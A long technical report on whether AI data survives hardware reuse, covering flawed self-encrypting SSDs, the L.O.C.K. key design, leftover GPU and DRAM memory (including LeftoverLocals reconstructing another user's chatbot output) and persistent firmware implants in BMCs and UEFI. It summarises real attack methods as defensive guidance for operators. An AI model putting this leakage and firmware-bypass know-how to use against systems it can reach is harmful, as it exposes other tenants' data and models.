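The flaws also affected users of BitLocker, the encryption software in Windows, because it switched off by default on drives that offered their own encryption. Microsoft changed that default in a preview version of Windows after Meijer and van Gastel published their findings. Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*, while Samsung updated its portable drives and recommended software encryption for the EVO models. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports, listed Western Digital, which owned Sandisk at the time, as affected. Seagate said its self-encrypting drives had certified protections against these attacks.

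Meijer and van Gastel advise users to add software encryption and not to rely on the drive's encryption alone. NIST warns in its draft that software encryption may leave keys on the same drive. An operator can address both concerns by encrypting in software, storing the keys on another machine and leaving the drive's own encryption on as a second layer.

Chandramouli and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of the standard for the encryption method in most self-encrypting drives recommends using one key for at most 1 TiB of data (about 1.1 TB) and sets a firm limit of 256 TiB. Using one key for a whole 3.84 TB cache drive would exceed the recommendation, and Chandramouli and colleagues expect that most self-encrypting drives may need changes.

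### The industry's redesign of drive keys

Large cloud companies have responded to doubts about drive encryption mostly by destroying their drives. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data center hardware designs, describes destruction as the cloud providers' default policy in one of its specifications (OCP, 2025). The specification cites Meijer and van Gastel's study to explain why these companies don't generally trust cryptographic erase. Huffman and Prewitt (2024), who work at Google and Microsoft, complained that implementations varied in quality, were tedious to audit and were extremely hard to fix once the drives were in use.

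The specification sets out a common design called L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), which aims to make cryptographic erase trustworthy enough for companies to reuse their drives. Each drive contains a separate security component that alone can read the keys that encrypt the data. The drive's main firmware can make the component load or erase a key but has no access to the key itself, so a bug in that firmware can't reveal it.

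The component needs several other keys at once to unlock a data key. One belongs to the owner of the data, and the operator can require more from outside parties. Another, the epoch key, exists only inside the drive and protects every data key on it. The component calculates the epoch key from two secrets. The drive stores one in flash and derives the other from a random number in fuses, which are bits that the chip can change permanently but can't move. Destroying either secret makes all the data on the drive unreadable.

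The fuses address the problem of old copies because wear leveling, which can leave earlier versions of a secret elsewhere in flash, can't do this with a fuse. The design should withstand an attacker with a government's resources who takes the drive apart or runs altered firmware on it. The security component also reports whether the two secrets are gone, so the operator doesn't have to rely only on a success message from the main firmware.

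L.O.C.K. still depends partly on the drive's main firmware, which has to pass on the erase request and manage the secret in flash, so OCP expects an outside review of each product. Google and Microsoft have committed to using the design in their storage products. CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the open-source code, included L.O.C.K. in version 2.1 of Caliptra, its design for a root of trust. A root of trust is the hardware component that checks other software before it runs. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced a talk by Samsung engineers on their continuing work to meet US government certification requirements. It isn't clear whether any drive with L.O.C.K. is on sale yet, and operators can't assume that the drives they already own have it.

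### What a remnant of AI data is worth

None of these studies tested model files, so the following is an inference from their sizes and the way training jobs write them.

A checkpoint is usually split across many drives, so data left on one drive would leak only part of the model. Suppose a training job spreads the 980 GB checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model evenly over 64 servers with eight cache drives each. Each of the 512 drives receives about 1.9 GB, or 0.2% of the checkpoint. Older checkpoints on the same drive would usually be earlier versions of the same piece, so they wouldn't supply the missing pieces. A language model passes every token through all its layers, so a fragment this small can't produce sensible text. The fragment may still reveal something about the model's design. It could be more valuable if the company adapted a public model, since then only the changes are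 secret.

By contrast, a server that runs a finished model for users may keep a complete local copy to speed up loading, and the 140 GB of weights for the same model fit easily on one 3.84 TB drive. If the erase command on that drive failed as badly as the worst one in Wei's test, the next owner would have a complete model. The risk also rises when all eight drives from one server leave together, because they may contain every piece of a smaller checkpoint.

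The type of data matters even more if a wipe leaves only scattered pages. A 16 KB page holds 8,192 weights at 2 bytes each, and nothing in the numbers shows where they belong in the model. Wei and colleagues could easily reassemble their fingerprints because they had given each one a serial number. Weights would be harder to put in order, but it may still be possible because some controllers store each page's logical address next to it. One page of Llama-3-70B's KV cache holds a twentieth of the data for a single token.

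Unlike model weights, agent state can be read from a single surviving page, which holds about 16,000 characters of plain text, enough for a whole conversation or several passwords. The 49 MB of text that a personal assistant collects in a year would fill about 3,000 pages. A wipe that missed 1% of them would leave 30, and any one of those could contain a password that still works. Operators should therefore cancel an agent's credentials when they retire its drive, even if the erase command reports success.

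## Does accelerator memory keep data between users?

Accelerator memory can keep a previous user's data in two ways. While the power is on, the next program may receive memory that nobody has cleared. Researchers have demonstrated this on many graphics cards, in some cases between two virtual machines that used the same card one after the other. After the power goes off, the memory cells lose their charge gradually, so some data may remain for seconds or minutes. This effect is well known in ordinary memory chips, but nobody appears to have published a measurement for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in today's data center accelerators.

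For a cloud provider, uncleared memory is a greater concern than fading memory cells, because the next tenant could read uncleared data with an ordinary program. Recovering data from fading cells usually takes physical access or very precise timing.

### Why a GPU may hand over uncleared memory

Before an operating system such as Linux gives a program main memory that another program has used, it erases the old contents. The operating system doesn't control a GPU's own memory, which the vendor's driver allocates to programs. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) reported that GPU hardware and drivers did not erase memory after use, and that vendors did not document what happened to it. Users had no way to erase some kinds of GPU memory themselves, including the kind that holds program code.

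A GPU has several kinds of memory, and each can leak data separately. Global memory is the large pool that holds model weights and KV caches. Each GPU in a DGX B300 has 288 GB of it. Each group of processing cores also has a small, fast scratch area on the chip, which programmers call local or shared memory. Registers, the smallest and fastest kind, hold the numbers a core is working on.

### The first experiments on NVIDIA cards

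*CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) tested two NVIDIA cards: a scientific-computing Tesla C2050 with 5 GB of memory and a consumer GeForce GT 640 with 2 GB. CUDA is NVIDIA's software platform for running general computations on its GPUs. One program wrote known values to the card, and a second program, in a different process, looked for them. Neither program needed administrator rights.

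| Memory | What the second program could read | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Global memory | everything, or a part if it requested a different amount of memory | the first program had ended |
| Shared memory | everything | the first program was still running |
| Registers | parts of the first program's global memory | GeForce only, even while the first program was using that memory |

NVIDIA's software cleared shared memory before a program exited but did not clear global memory. The register leak was probably a bug in how the driver kept programs apart, so only NVIDIA could fix it. The leak let a second program read the first program's data but not change the first program's results.

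Di Pietro and colleagues looked for data left behind by an encryption program that ran on the GPU. They recovered the original text or part of the encryption key in about 30% of attempts on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla. A 128-bit key takes up only 16 bytes, so even a very small remnant can expose it.

Di Pietro and colleagues suspected that GPU makers had left memory uncleared for speed. In their tests, the time needed to clear global memory grew in proportion to its size. Today's memory is far larger but also far faster. At an assumed 4 TB per second, writing zeros to all 288 GB on a current GPU would take about 0.07 seconds. A cloud provider could easily spare that time when a customer leaves. Clearing memory after every small task would slow the GPU more, because it can run thousands of these tasks in a short time.

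### What survived a reboot

In 2014, Maurice, Neumann and colleagues tested whether data could also pass between virtual machines (*Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*). They used NVIDIA cards of the same two generations, two common programs for running virtual machines (Xen and KVM), and a GPU server rented from Amazon. In each test, one program wrote recognizable text to global memory, the researchers took an action that might clear the memory, and a second program searched for the text.

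The results depended on whether error correction (ECC) was turned on. With ECC on, the GPU stores extra check bits with the data so it can repair bits that flip by accident.

| Action between the two programs | Data readable with ECC off? | Data readable with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|
| Change of user | yes | yes, if the driver stayed loaded |
| Soft reboot, with the power on | yes | no |
| GPU reset | yes | no |
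| New virtual machine in place of the old one | yes | no |
| Hard reboot, with the power cut | no | no |

With ECC off, data on these cards survived everything short of a power cut.

The protection in the right-hand column came from the driver, which wrote zeros to the memory when it loaded, but only with ECC on. This was presumably so that the data and the check bits would match from the start. Maurice and colleagues concluded that NVIDIA had built the zeroing to support error correction, not for security.

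Two ordinary settings, neither obviously related to confidentiality, could therefore disable the erasure. An operator might turn off ECC because it used 12.5% of the memory, or turn on "persistence mode", which keeps the driver loaded between jobs so that they start faster.

Maurice and colleagues did not find data from other customers on Amazon's servers, where ECC was on and persistence mode off by default. They pointed out that a customer who switched ECC off might lose the protection. When asked, Amazon's security team said it already dealt with the problem before giving a server to a new customer, but did not explain how.

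Researchers also tried clearing GPU memory with a program that requests as much of it as it can get and overwrites it. Some of the old data remained, because the driver doesn't guarantee that one program can obtain all the memory. Overwriting a solid-state drive through its normal interface can miss data for much the same reason. The GPU's manufacturer and the cloud provider are best placed to clear it completely.

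### Pictures from leftover memory

Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) showed in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* that pictures can be recognized in leftover GPU memory, even though the bytes have no labels and vendors don't publish how they arrange them. Some people still considered the risk low for those two reasons. The researchers tested consumer cards from AMD and NVIDIA, and their software found pictures and worked out their dimensions by relying on the similarity between neighboring rows.

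Zhou and colleagues recovered all 29 photographs that a test program had loaded before exiting without clearing the memory. They then repeated the test across virtual machines on an AMD card. One virtual machine loaded the photographs and shut down, and another started on the same hardware without the physical machine being restarted. They recovered 25 photographs completely and two partially, but not the other two. They thought the longer gap had given other software time to overwrite some of the memory.

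They also found data left behind by everyday programs. After someone viewed a Gmail inbox in Google Chrome, GPU memory contained 113 recoverable image fragments, which together showed the user's email address, senders' names and the beginnings of subject lines. Adobe Reader, the image editor GIMP and the mathematics program Matlab also left usable data.

Nobody in these studies tried to recover a language model from global memory. Weights don't have the regular patterns of a photograph, which should make them harder to recognize. But Zhou and colleagues found that the GPU returned leftover bytes in their original order, however it rearranged them internally. The remains of a model in uncleared global memory would therefore probably be in much better order than the scattered 16 KB pages on a badly wiped drive. Since a 70-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU in a DGX B300, a single uncleared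 GPU could expose a complete model.

### LeftoverLocals

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), of the security company Trail of Bits, found in *LeftoverLocals* that GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm let one program read what another had left in local memory. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card, each reading yielded about 5.5 MB, which is all of the card's local memory (84 groups of cores with 64 KB each). While the card answered one query with a 7-billion-parameter language model, the leak came to about 181 MB, or some 33 full readings.

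Sorensen and Khlaaf reconstructed another user's chat responses from the 181 MB as the model produced them, although a model of that size has 14 GB of weights at 2 bytes each. Local memory is where the GPU puts the numbers it is using most, and at one point these included the input to the model's last layer. Anyone who has a copy of the same model can calculate the next word from that input. The reconstructed text had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easily good enough to understand.

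The demonstration required the victim to be using a publicly available model and the eavesdropping program to be running on the same GPU at the same time. The flaw therefore mainly endangers people who share a GPU, and a wipe at the end of a customer's rental would come too late to prevent the eavesdropping.

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested 11 devices and worked with seven GPU makers before they published. By February 1, 2024, the position was as follows:

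| GPU maker | Leak | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | on all the AMD devices tested | AMD was still considering its options; Google had planned a mitigation for its ChromeOS computers |
| Apple | on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | fixed in A17 and M3 chips and on some older devices, but the MacBook still leaked in January |
| Qualcomm | on two phones | new firmware for some devices |
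| Imagination | not on the device tested, but Google found it on others | new driver software in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA, Arm | none confirmed; both companies said their devices were unaffected | none needed |
| Intel | none found; Intel did not reply | none |

NVIDIA may have been unaffected because the earlier studies had alerted it to this kind of leak, Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest.

One driver for AMD cards already cleared local memory, but in a separate task after each program, so another program could run in between and read the data. Sorensen and Khlaaf therefore recommend that GPUs clear the memory as an inseparable part of finishing a program. Until a vendor provides this, programmers can make their own GPU code clear the local memory it has used. This is difficult for most AI companies because their GPU code is usually deep inside libraries written by others.

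Sorensen and Khlaaf observed the leak on Linux servers with several users, including between containers, which isolate programs sharing one operating system. They thought customers of the large cloud providers were probably safer, because these companies tend to give each customer a whole GPU or a physically separate part of one, but they had no conclusive evidence, since outsiders can see little of how cloud systems work.

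### How long do memory cells hold their charge?

When accelerator memory loses power, its data fades at a rate that depends on the chip and the temperature.

Main memory and HBM are both DRAM, so they need constant refreshing. For the HBM2 chips in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026), the memory controller sends a refresh command every 3.9 microseconds on average and refreshes every cell within about 32 milliseconds.

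Most memory cells hold their data much longer than the 32-millisecond refresh interval, which manufacturers choose to suit the weakest cells at the highest permitted temperature. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) describes a test of 24 ordinary DRAM chips from three manufacturers at room temperature. No errors appeared until the refresh interval reached about 1 second, some 16 times the standard 64 milliseconds for those chips, and even then only the weakest cells had failed.

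Heat makes the data fade much faster. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017), a review that also covers DRAM, reports that a DRAM cell that holds its data for 3 seconds at 45 °C holds it for only 246 milliseconds at 85 °C. An accelerator that has just finished a heavy job should therefore lose its data faster than one that has been idle. Cooling the chips slows the loss and gives an attacker more time.

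In a cold-boot attack, someone restarts a machine, or removes its memory modules, and reads the data before it fades. *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier results for main memory. Data generally decayed within seconds in the older DDR1 and DDR2 generations, but experiments on more recent chips found that some data lasted for minutes.

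Zhang and colleagues then measured DDR4, a newer type of memory, on AMD Alveo U280 accelerator cards that researchers could rent through the Open Cloud Testbed, an academic cloud service. The U280 is built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and its memory controller is one of those circuits. When a user logs out, the service resets the FPGA, which removes the controller. The memory still has power, but nothing refreshes it.

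The researchers filled 4 GB of memory with known data, stopped the refreshing and read the memory back after different intervals:

| Time without refreshing | What was still correct |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 30% to 50% of 4-byte words |
| about 18 minutes | under 1% of 4-byte words, but 86% of individual bits |

The second row matters most, because the service took a little over 17 minutes on average to prepare the card for its next user. That user could then read the memory in the ordinary way. A photograph the researchers had stored beforehand was still recognizable when read back, though discolored and somewhat distorted.

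The usefulness of such data would depend on its format. If errors hit each bit independently and 86% of the bits are correct, about 30% of one-byte text characters would come through intact, but only 9% of two-byte model weights. A model with errors in nine out of ten weights would be unlikely to work without extensive repair. A conversation might still be partly readable, because people and language models are good at guessing missing letters.

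The refresh does not stop when a customer leaves an FPGA card that others are still using. The controller keeps running for the remaining customers and also refreshes the departed customer's data, which stays intact until something overwrites it. Zhang and colleagues found that the common software for these cards leaves it to users to clear the memory. Some cloud services clear it themselves, and the paper gives Amazon's F1 servers as an example.

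### The missing measurement for HBM

The Alveo U280 also contains HBM, but Zhang and colleagues measured only its DDR4. Some studies have tested real HBM2 chips. One, cited in *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023), used errors from memory cells losing their charge to estimate the chips' temperature. None of these studies appears to report how much data is still readable in an accelerator's HBM a given time after the power goes off.

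The DDR4 figures are a poor guide to HBM, which is a different type of chip and sits next to a very hot processor. That heat should shorten the time data remains readable. The 18-minute result also comes from memory that still had power, and memory may behave differently after a full power cut. The closest evidence for GPUs comes from Maurice and colleagues' tests, in which a hard reboot left nothing readable, but those cards had older memory and the tests did not measure how long the data took to decay.

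HBM is also harder to access physically. Main memory comes in modules that someone can move to another computer, whereas HBM, as Guo and Tomlinson note in their draft for NIST, shares a package with the accelerator. An attacker would normally have to restart the accelerator and read the memory through it before the start-up software or the driver cleared any of it.

Without a measurement of how long HBM keeps data after power is cut, nobody can give a safe waiting time. Operators who need certainty should overwrite the memory while the accelerator is running and treat the power cut as extra protection.

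### Protection on current accelerators

NVIDIA now offers a confidential computing mode that clears memory as a deliberate security measure. Confidential computing processes data in an isolated part of the hardware so that even the cloud provider can't read it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that NVIDIA introduced this for GPUs with its Hopper generation, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the later Blackwell and Rubin generations as also supported.

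On the H100, a Hopper GPU, switching confidential mode on or off requires a particular kind of reset, which scrubs the GPU's memory and returns its registers and on-chip memory to a known state before the next tenant gets the GPU. The reset covers every kind of memory that leaked in the 2013 experiments. NVIDIA says that in confidential mode the driver also encrypts data and commands before they cross the connection between the main processor and the GPU.

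Confidential mode needs particular processors, and an operator has to turn it on. The scrubbing NVIDIA promises for this mode doesn't show what happens to memory in normal mode when a job ends or an administrator runs an ordinary reset. An operator who relies on either of those to clear global memory should ask the vendor to confirm in writing that it does, and under which settings.

When several customers share one GPU, their data also has to be kept apart while they use it. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) compares NVIDIA's three ways of sharing a GPU. Multi-Process Service runs several programs together without fully separating their memory, so it is unsuitable for customers who don't trust each other. Virtual GPUs give each customer a separate range of memory addresses. Multi-Instance GPU provides the most separation by dividing the cores,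 memory and caches into separate portions. Separating simultaneous customers doesn't ensure that a portion is cleared before its next customer arrives, so the operator has to check both.

Guo and Tomlinson warned about uncleared accelerator memory as recently as July 2026, without giving a measurement or naming a product. They recommended confidential computing as one protection. Their warning is a good reason for operators to check, but it is not evidence that a particular accelerator leaks today.

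The experiments themselves apply to current data center accelerators only in part:

| Study | Hardware tested | Bearing on current data center accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Di Pietro and colleagues; Maurice and colleagues | NVIDIA cards from two generations that were current in 2013 | The results don't carry over directly, because chips and drivers have changed. They do show that clearing can depend on unrelated settings. |
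| Zhou and colleagues | consumer cards from AMD and NVIDIA | The results don't carry over directly, but unlabeled data offers little protection on any hardware. |
| Sorensen and Khlaaf | consumer and mobile devices | NVIDIA says its GPUs are unaffected. The tests did not include AMD's data center accelerators. |
| Zhang and colleagues | DDR4 on an FPGA card | The results apply to FPGA cards with the same kind of memory controller, but give no decay time for HBM. |

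No comparable independent test of an H100 or newer data center GPU seems to be public. Most published evidence of leaks therefore comes from old or consumer hardware, and most evidence of protection comes from vendors.

Clearing the accelerator also leaves the host computer's main memory untouched. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined language-model servers that people run on consumer machines and recovered prompts from 11 of 12 previous tenants in main memory. Even when an NVIDIA GPU did part of the computation, one request to a 9-billion-parameter model left nine copies of a marked prompt in main memory, because the server still handles the text there. The operating system erases memory when it passes from one program to another, but this probably doesn't help here, since a model server may answer many users without exiting. The operator would have to restart the server between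 tenants, or make it erase each prompt after use, even if the GPU's own memory were clean.

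## Can altered firmware outlast a reinstalled server?

Altered firmware can survive a reinstall of the operating system, and in a few publicly known attacks it did. Unlike data left on a drive, it runs again the next time the server starts. The malicious programs that researchers have found in firmware were small, and none contained an AI model.

### Why reimaging leaves firmware alone

Reinstalling a server writes a new operating system to its drives, but most firmware is on separate flash chips that ordinary disk commands can't reach. Each component also has its own firmware update procedure. Operators have a reason to avoid rewriting firmware unnecessarily, because a failed update can leave a component unable to start.

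| Component | What its firmware does | Why a change there would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard (UEFI) | starts the processor and memory, then loads the operating system | it runs before any security software |
| BMC | lets administrators manage the server remotely | it can restart, reinstall and update the server |
| Network card | moves data between the server and the network | traffic passes through it |
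| Drive controller | maps addresses to flash and carries out erase commands | it handles all the stored data |
| Accelerator | starts the chip and manages its hardware | it runs beneath the driver |

UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) is the standard for start-up software on modern motherboards. Guo and Tomlinson list all five components in their draft for NIST and count firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centers. Tampered firmware in most of these components can survive even a disk replacement, but a drive's own firmware is removed with it.

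The draft also mentions that a UEFI attack can reside in a small partition of start-up files on the system drive or in the flash chip on the motherboard. An installer that erases and repartitions the system drive, as NVIDIA's does, should remove malicious code from the partition, but it doesn't change the chip.

Administrators often use the BMC to start the reinstallation, but the wipe does not reach the BMC itself. According to Guo and Tomlinson, a BMC can also apply firmware updates and change how the server boots, so an operator who suspects the BMC has to check the motherboard's firmware as well.

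### Implants in real attacks

Drive firmware came to public attention in February 2015, when the security company Kaspersky reported that a group of attackers it called Equation had tools for replacing the firmware in drives from more than a dozen brands. Kaspersky said the altered firmware would survive formatting the drive and reinstalling the operating system. It had found only a few victims, which suggests the attackers saved the technique for targets they considered especially valuable.

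In September 2018, the security company ESET described LoJax, the first UEFI implant found in a real attack. The attackers targeted government organizations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. LoJax was in the motherboard's flash chip, so reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk would not remove it. ESET advised victims to rewrite the chip with clean firmware or, if that was impossible, to replace the motherboard. Kaspersky has since reported several more UEFI implants, including MoonBounce in 2022, which it found on a single machine.

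The case closest to a data center is iLOBleed, a rootkit for Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), the BMC that HPE builds into its ProLiant servers. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021) reports that Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, had since 2020 investigated several incidents at Iranian organizations in which attackers used altered iLO firmware to survive reinstallation.

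The attackers appear to have used iLOBleed only to destroy data. It erased the server's disks and was set to do so again at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the server could lose everything again. Amnpardaz thought this a strange use for such expensive malware, since destroying data makes discovery more likely. Security Affairs quotes the company as saying it knew of no earlier report of real-world malware in iLO firmware.

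HPE (2022) responded that only the fourth generation of iLO was affected and that it had patched the underlying vulnerability in 2017. The Record mentions old iLO flaws as only one of several theories about how the attackers got in. HPE told customers to install the 2017 updates, but Amnpardaz had found that firmware upgrades could not remove the implant. Both can be right, because an update fixes the vulnerability on a clean server, but a controller that attackers have already altered can't be relied on to replace its own firmware or to correctly report that it has done so.

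Amnpardaz therefore released an open-source tool that copies the firmware from an iLO controller and compares it with a list of known good versions. Padvish's *HP iLO Security*, the company's page about the tool, describes it as a way to detect any manipulation of the firmware, not only iLOBleed.

### A changed bit on a rented server

Cloudborne, by contrast, was a test that used a harmless change. It involved bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines that a cloud provider rents to one customer after another, giving each direct access to the hardware. *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) describes how researchers at Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, tested whether a change to the BMC would survive IBM's preparation of a server for its next customer.

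They rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer service and recorded its serial numbers. They then changed a single bit of the BMC's firmware, inside a comment in a text file where it could have no effect, and added an administrator account to the BMC. After returning the server, they used a different customer account to rent machines until they got the same one back. The results were mixed:

| What the researchers checked | After IBM had prepared the server again |
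|---|---|
| The added administrator account | gone |
| The changed firmware | still there |
| The BMC's logs | still there |
| The BMC's main password | unchanged |

IBM's process had evidently dealt with accounts but did not rewrite the firmware. The logs were an ordinary data leak, since they could show the next customer what the previous one had done. The unchanged password would make it easier for a former customer who knew it to take control of the machine later. Only the firmware result concerns code that could run again. It showed that IBM would have missed a similar but harmful change, not that anyone had made one.

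The test also shows that checking the version number is not enough to detect altered firmware. The server had the latest BMC firmware when Eclypsium rented it, and changing one bit of a comment doesn't change the version.

IBM (2019) announced that it would reinstall factory firmware on every BMC before giving the server to another customer, even if the BMC already reported the current version. It would also erase the logs and generate new passwords. IBM had found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. It noted that each customer's BMCs were on a separate private network, and argued that a BMC's limited processing power and memory made such attacks difficult.

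IBM rated the problem as low severity, according to Barth in *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*, while Eclypsium gave it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium argued that a BMC needs little computing power to do harm because it can access the main server's memory and files and send data to an outside network. The iLOBleed attacks support this view, since they used a management controller of the same general type to destroy the data on much more powerful machines.

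Eclypsium had first written to IBM in September 2018, more than five months before the announcement. Eclypsium said other providers had the same problem because they also used vulnerable hardware and passed it from customer to customer.

### When the signature check fails

A manufacturer can keep altered firmware out by signing its updates. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. Before installing an update, the BMC recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Eclypsium noted in 2019 that some BMCs didn't check signatures. More recent work on Supermicro, a large server manufacturer, shows that a BMC can perform the check and still accept altered firmware.

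NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Ivanov (2025) reported in *Broken Trust* that colleagues at the security company Binarly had found a way around the fix, along with a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. In both cases, the check relied too heavily on information in the uploaded file to decide which parts of the firmware to verify.

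Supermicro also patched these two flaws, but Binarly bypassed both patches. Supermicro released new patches in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, examined the new code and confirmed that it solved the problem, more than a year after the first disclosure. An administrator who had installed every update would still have had a vulnerable BMC for most of 2025.

The flaws affected dozens of motherboard models. An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to exploit them, and a bare-metal customer may have that access legitimately. Supermicro rated the September flaws as high severity, at 7.2 out of 10, and said it knew of no malicious use of either those flaws or the ones it patched in January. As far as anyone has reported, the flaws have been exploited only in laboratory demonstrations, although Binarly did get its own code to run on real hardware whenever the BMC started.

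A hardware root of trust should catch altered firmware even if the update check has failed. But on one of the motherboards, Binarly's Ivanov found that it verified only the bootloader, the program that runs first. Nothing verified the BMC's operating-system kernel, which the bootloader starts, so an altered kernel ran normally.

In January 2026, Ivanov also tried to install older, vulnerable firmware that still carried valid signatures, but the new checks blocked it. He still had reservations, because Supermicro was using the same signing keys and, on one board, the new checks ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the previous ones had run in a protected environment.

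### AI servers and the size of firmware chips

None of the reports of these implants mentions an AI system as victim or attacker, and none of the implants was in an accelerator's firmware. This is limited evidence of safety, because such implants could go undetected. The Record observed in 2021 that very few security tools could detect malware at the level of iLO. Guo and Tomlinson describe no accelerator implant, but they write that the hardware, firmware and drivers around AI accelerators often lack sufficient monitoring.

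The management controllers in AI servers have flaws. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced fixes for the BMCs and other management controllers in its DGX and HGX servers. A security team at CoreWeave, which rents out GPU servers, found another flaw in Supermicro's BMCs that Supermicro said could allow "permanent compromise of the controller". The attacker would need administrator privileges, and Supermicro again knew of no malicious use. Encouragingly, two of the discoveries came from companies that build or operate AI servers.

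Researchers continue to find flaws in BMCs. In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. runZero's scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. The following month, todb (2026) announced in *Lights Out* critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, that let an attacker bypass the login or gain extra privileges.

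Motherboard firmware has a similar problem because manufacturers share so much code. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, describes a flaw in EDK2, an open-source codebase that virtually all major manufacturers use for their servers' UEFI firmware. The flaw can allow malicious code to run during start-up, but only on machines with particular network-boot settings, which are common in data centers. Harper adds that an attack would need tuning for the specific hardware, and that patches were available or on their way. Finding any of these weaknesses in a server doesn't mean that an implant is present.

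A large model's weights can't fit in a firmware chip, which usually holds tens of megabytes. On one of the Supermicro motherboards that Binarly examined, the entire BMC image, including the BMC's operating system, is limited to 64 MB. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, more than 2,000 times as much. A BMC also has far too little processing power to run such a model.

This limit applies to weights and does little to rule out other harm. iLOBleed did its damage with a small program, as did the other implants that researchers have found. An operator who finds altered firmware should therefore treat the server as compromised, however little code is involved.

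### What each defense catches and misses

No single measure achieves everything that NIST's firmware guidelines, SP 800-193, recommend.

| Defense | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | altered firmware, before the component installs it | flaws in the check, stolen signing keys, and changes that bypass the update process |
| Hardware root of trust | altered start-up code, before it runs | later code that nothing verifies, and components outside its reach |
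| Measured boot | nothing by itself, but it records what ran | anything it doesn't measure |
| Attestation | firmware that differs from an approved version | components that don't report, and flaws in approved versions |
| Reflashing between tenants | changes that nobody has noticed | components left off the list, and updates that didn't really happen |

In measured boot, each stage of the start-up process hashes the next stage before running it and records the result in a security chip. Until the machine restarts, software can add to this record but can't rewrite it. The server boots even if its firmware has been altered, so the record helps only if someone checks it.

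In attestation, the chip signs the recorded hashes and sends them to another machine, which compares them with those of approved firmware. This would have exposed the bit Eclypsium changed if the BMC's firmware had been measured. Often it isn't, because measurement usually begins with the main processor's firmware, and the BMC is a separate computer that starts by itself. Network cards, drives and accelerators also need their own means of reporting. A server can therefore pass attestation with altered firmware in a component that the check didn't cover.

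Even complete measurements may not show changes made in memory after start-up, because they describe what the machine loaded as it booted. Flawed firmware also passes the check if its version is on the approved list. During 2025, for example, a Supermicro BMC with the manufacturer's latest firmware would have matched its expected hash while still being open to Binarly's attack.

A customer who rents a bare-metal server usually has to trust what the provider says about its firmware. Attestation could let customers check the firmware themselves if the provider allowed them to compare its measurements with the manufacturer's published values. IBM's *How well do you know your hypervisor and firmware* describes checks that the provider performs in newer IBM Cloud systems. IBM verifies signatures before installing firmware, and a security module then checks the system firmware at every boot, before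 the main processor starts. The firmware then verifies the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines.

Reflashing, which means overwriting a component's firmware with a clean copy, lets the operator remove changes without detecting them first. That is why IBM's decision to reflash every BMC was better than reflashing only those that looked out of date. Eclypsium recommends that providers reflash the UEFI firmware and the BMC when a customer leaves, and check the firmware of other components for changes. It also suggests that customers who don't want to rely on the provider consider reflashing a server themselves when they receive it.

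If the operator relies on a suspect BMC to replace its own firmware and confirm the update, the result is no more reliable than the BMC. The operator can avoid this by using an independent route, such as a separate trusted chip that can write directly to the BMC's flash. The operator should also read the firmware back afterwards without relying on the BMC, and compare it with the manufacturer's copy.

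Administrators can reduce the number of BMCs that need such treatment by keeping them off the public internet and fixing known flaws. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that runZero has released a free tool that scans a network for vulnerable BMCs. Finding out whether an attacker has already entered one requires checking the firmware itself. If a component allows neither that check nor a trustworthy reflash, the safe course is to replace it, as ESET advised for motherboards with LoJax.

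## Which copies lie outside the wiped machine?

The copy of a model most likely to survive a wipe is an ordinary file on another machine. The wipe never reached it, so anyone with the right access can open it as usual, without having to recover data from spare flash or a memory chip that is losing its contents. Companies make such copies deliberately, so that they don't lose weeks of training when a machine fails and can start new servers quickly. A well-run AI service may therefore have more of these copies than a poorly run one.

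### Ordinary copies of the weights

Training produces the most copies. Teams write checkpoints to shared storage, which usually replicates them in case a disk or a whole site fails. If a company keeps 50 checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model, with a replica of each in another region and a third copy in a backup, it has 150 copies. At 980 GB each, they take up 147 TB. If each checkpoint is split into 512 shards, deleting the model means deleting 76,800 files, none of which are on the training servers.

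A finished model leaves further copies as it moves into use:

| Copy | Why it exists | What an ordinary deletion can leave |
|---|---|---|
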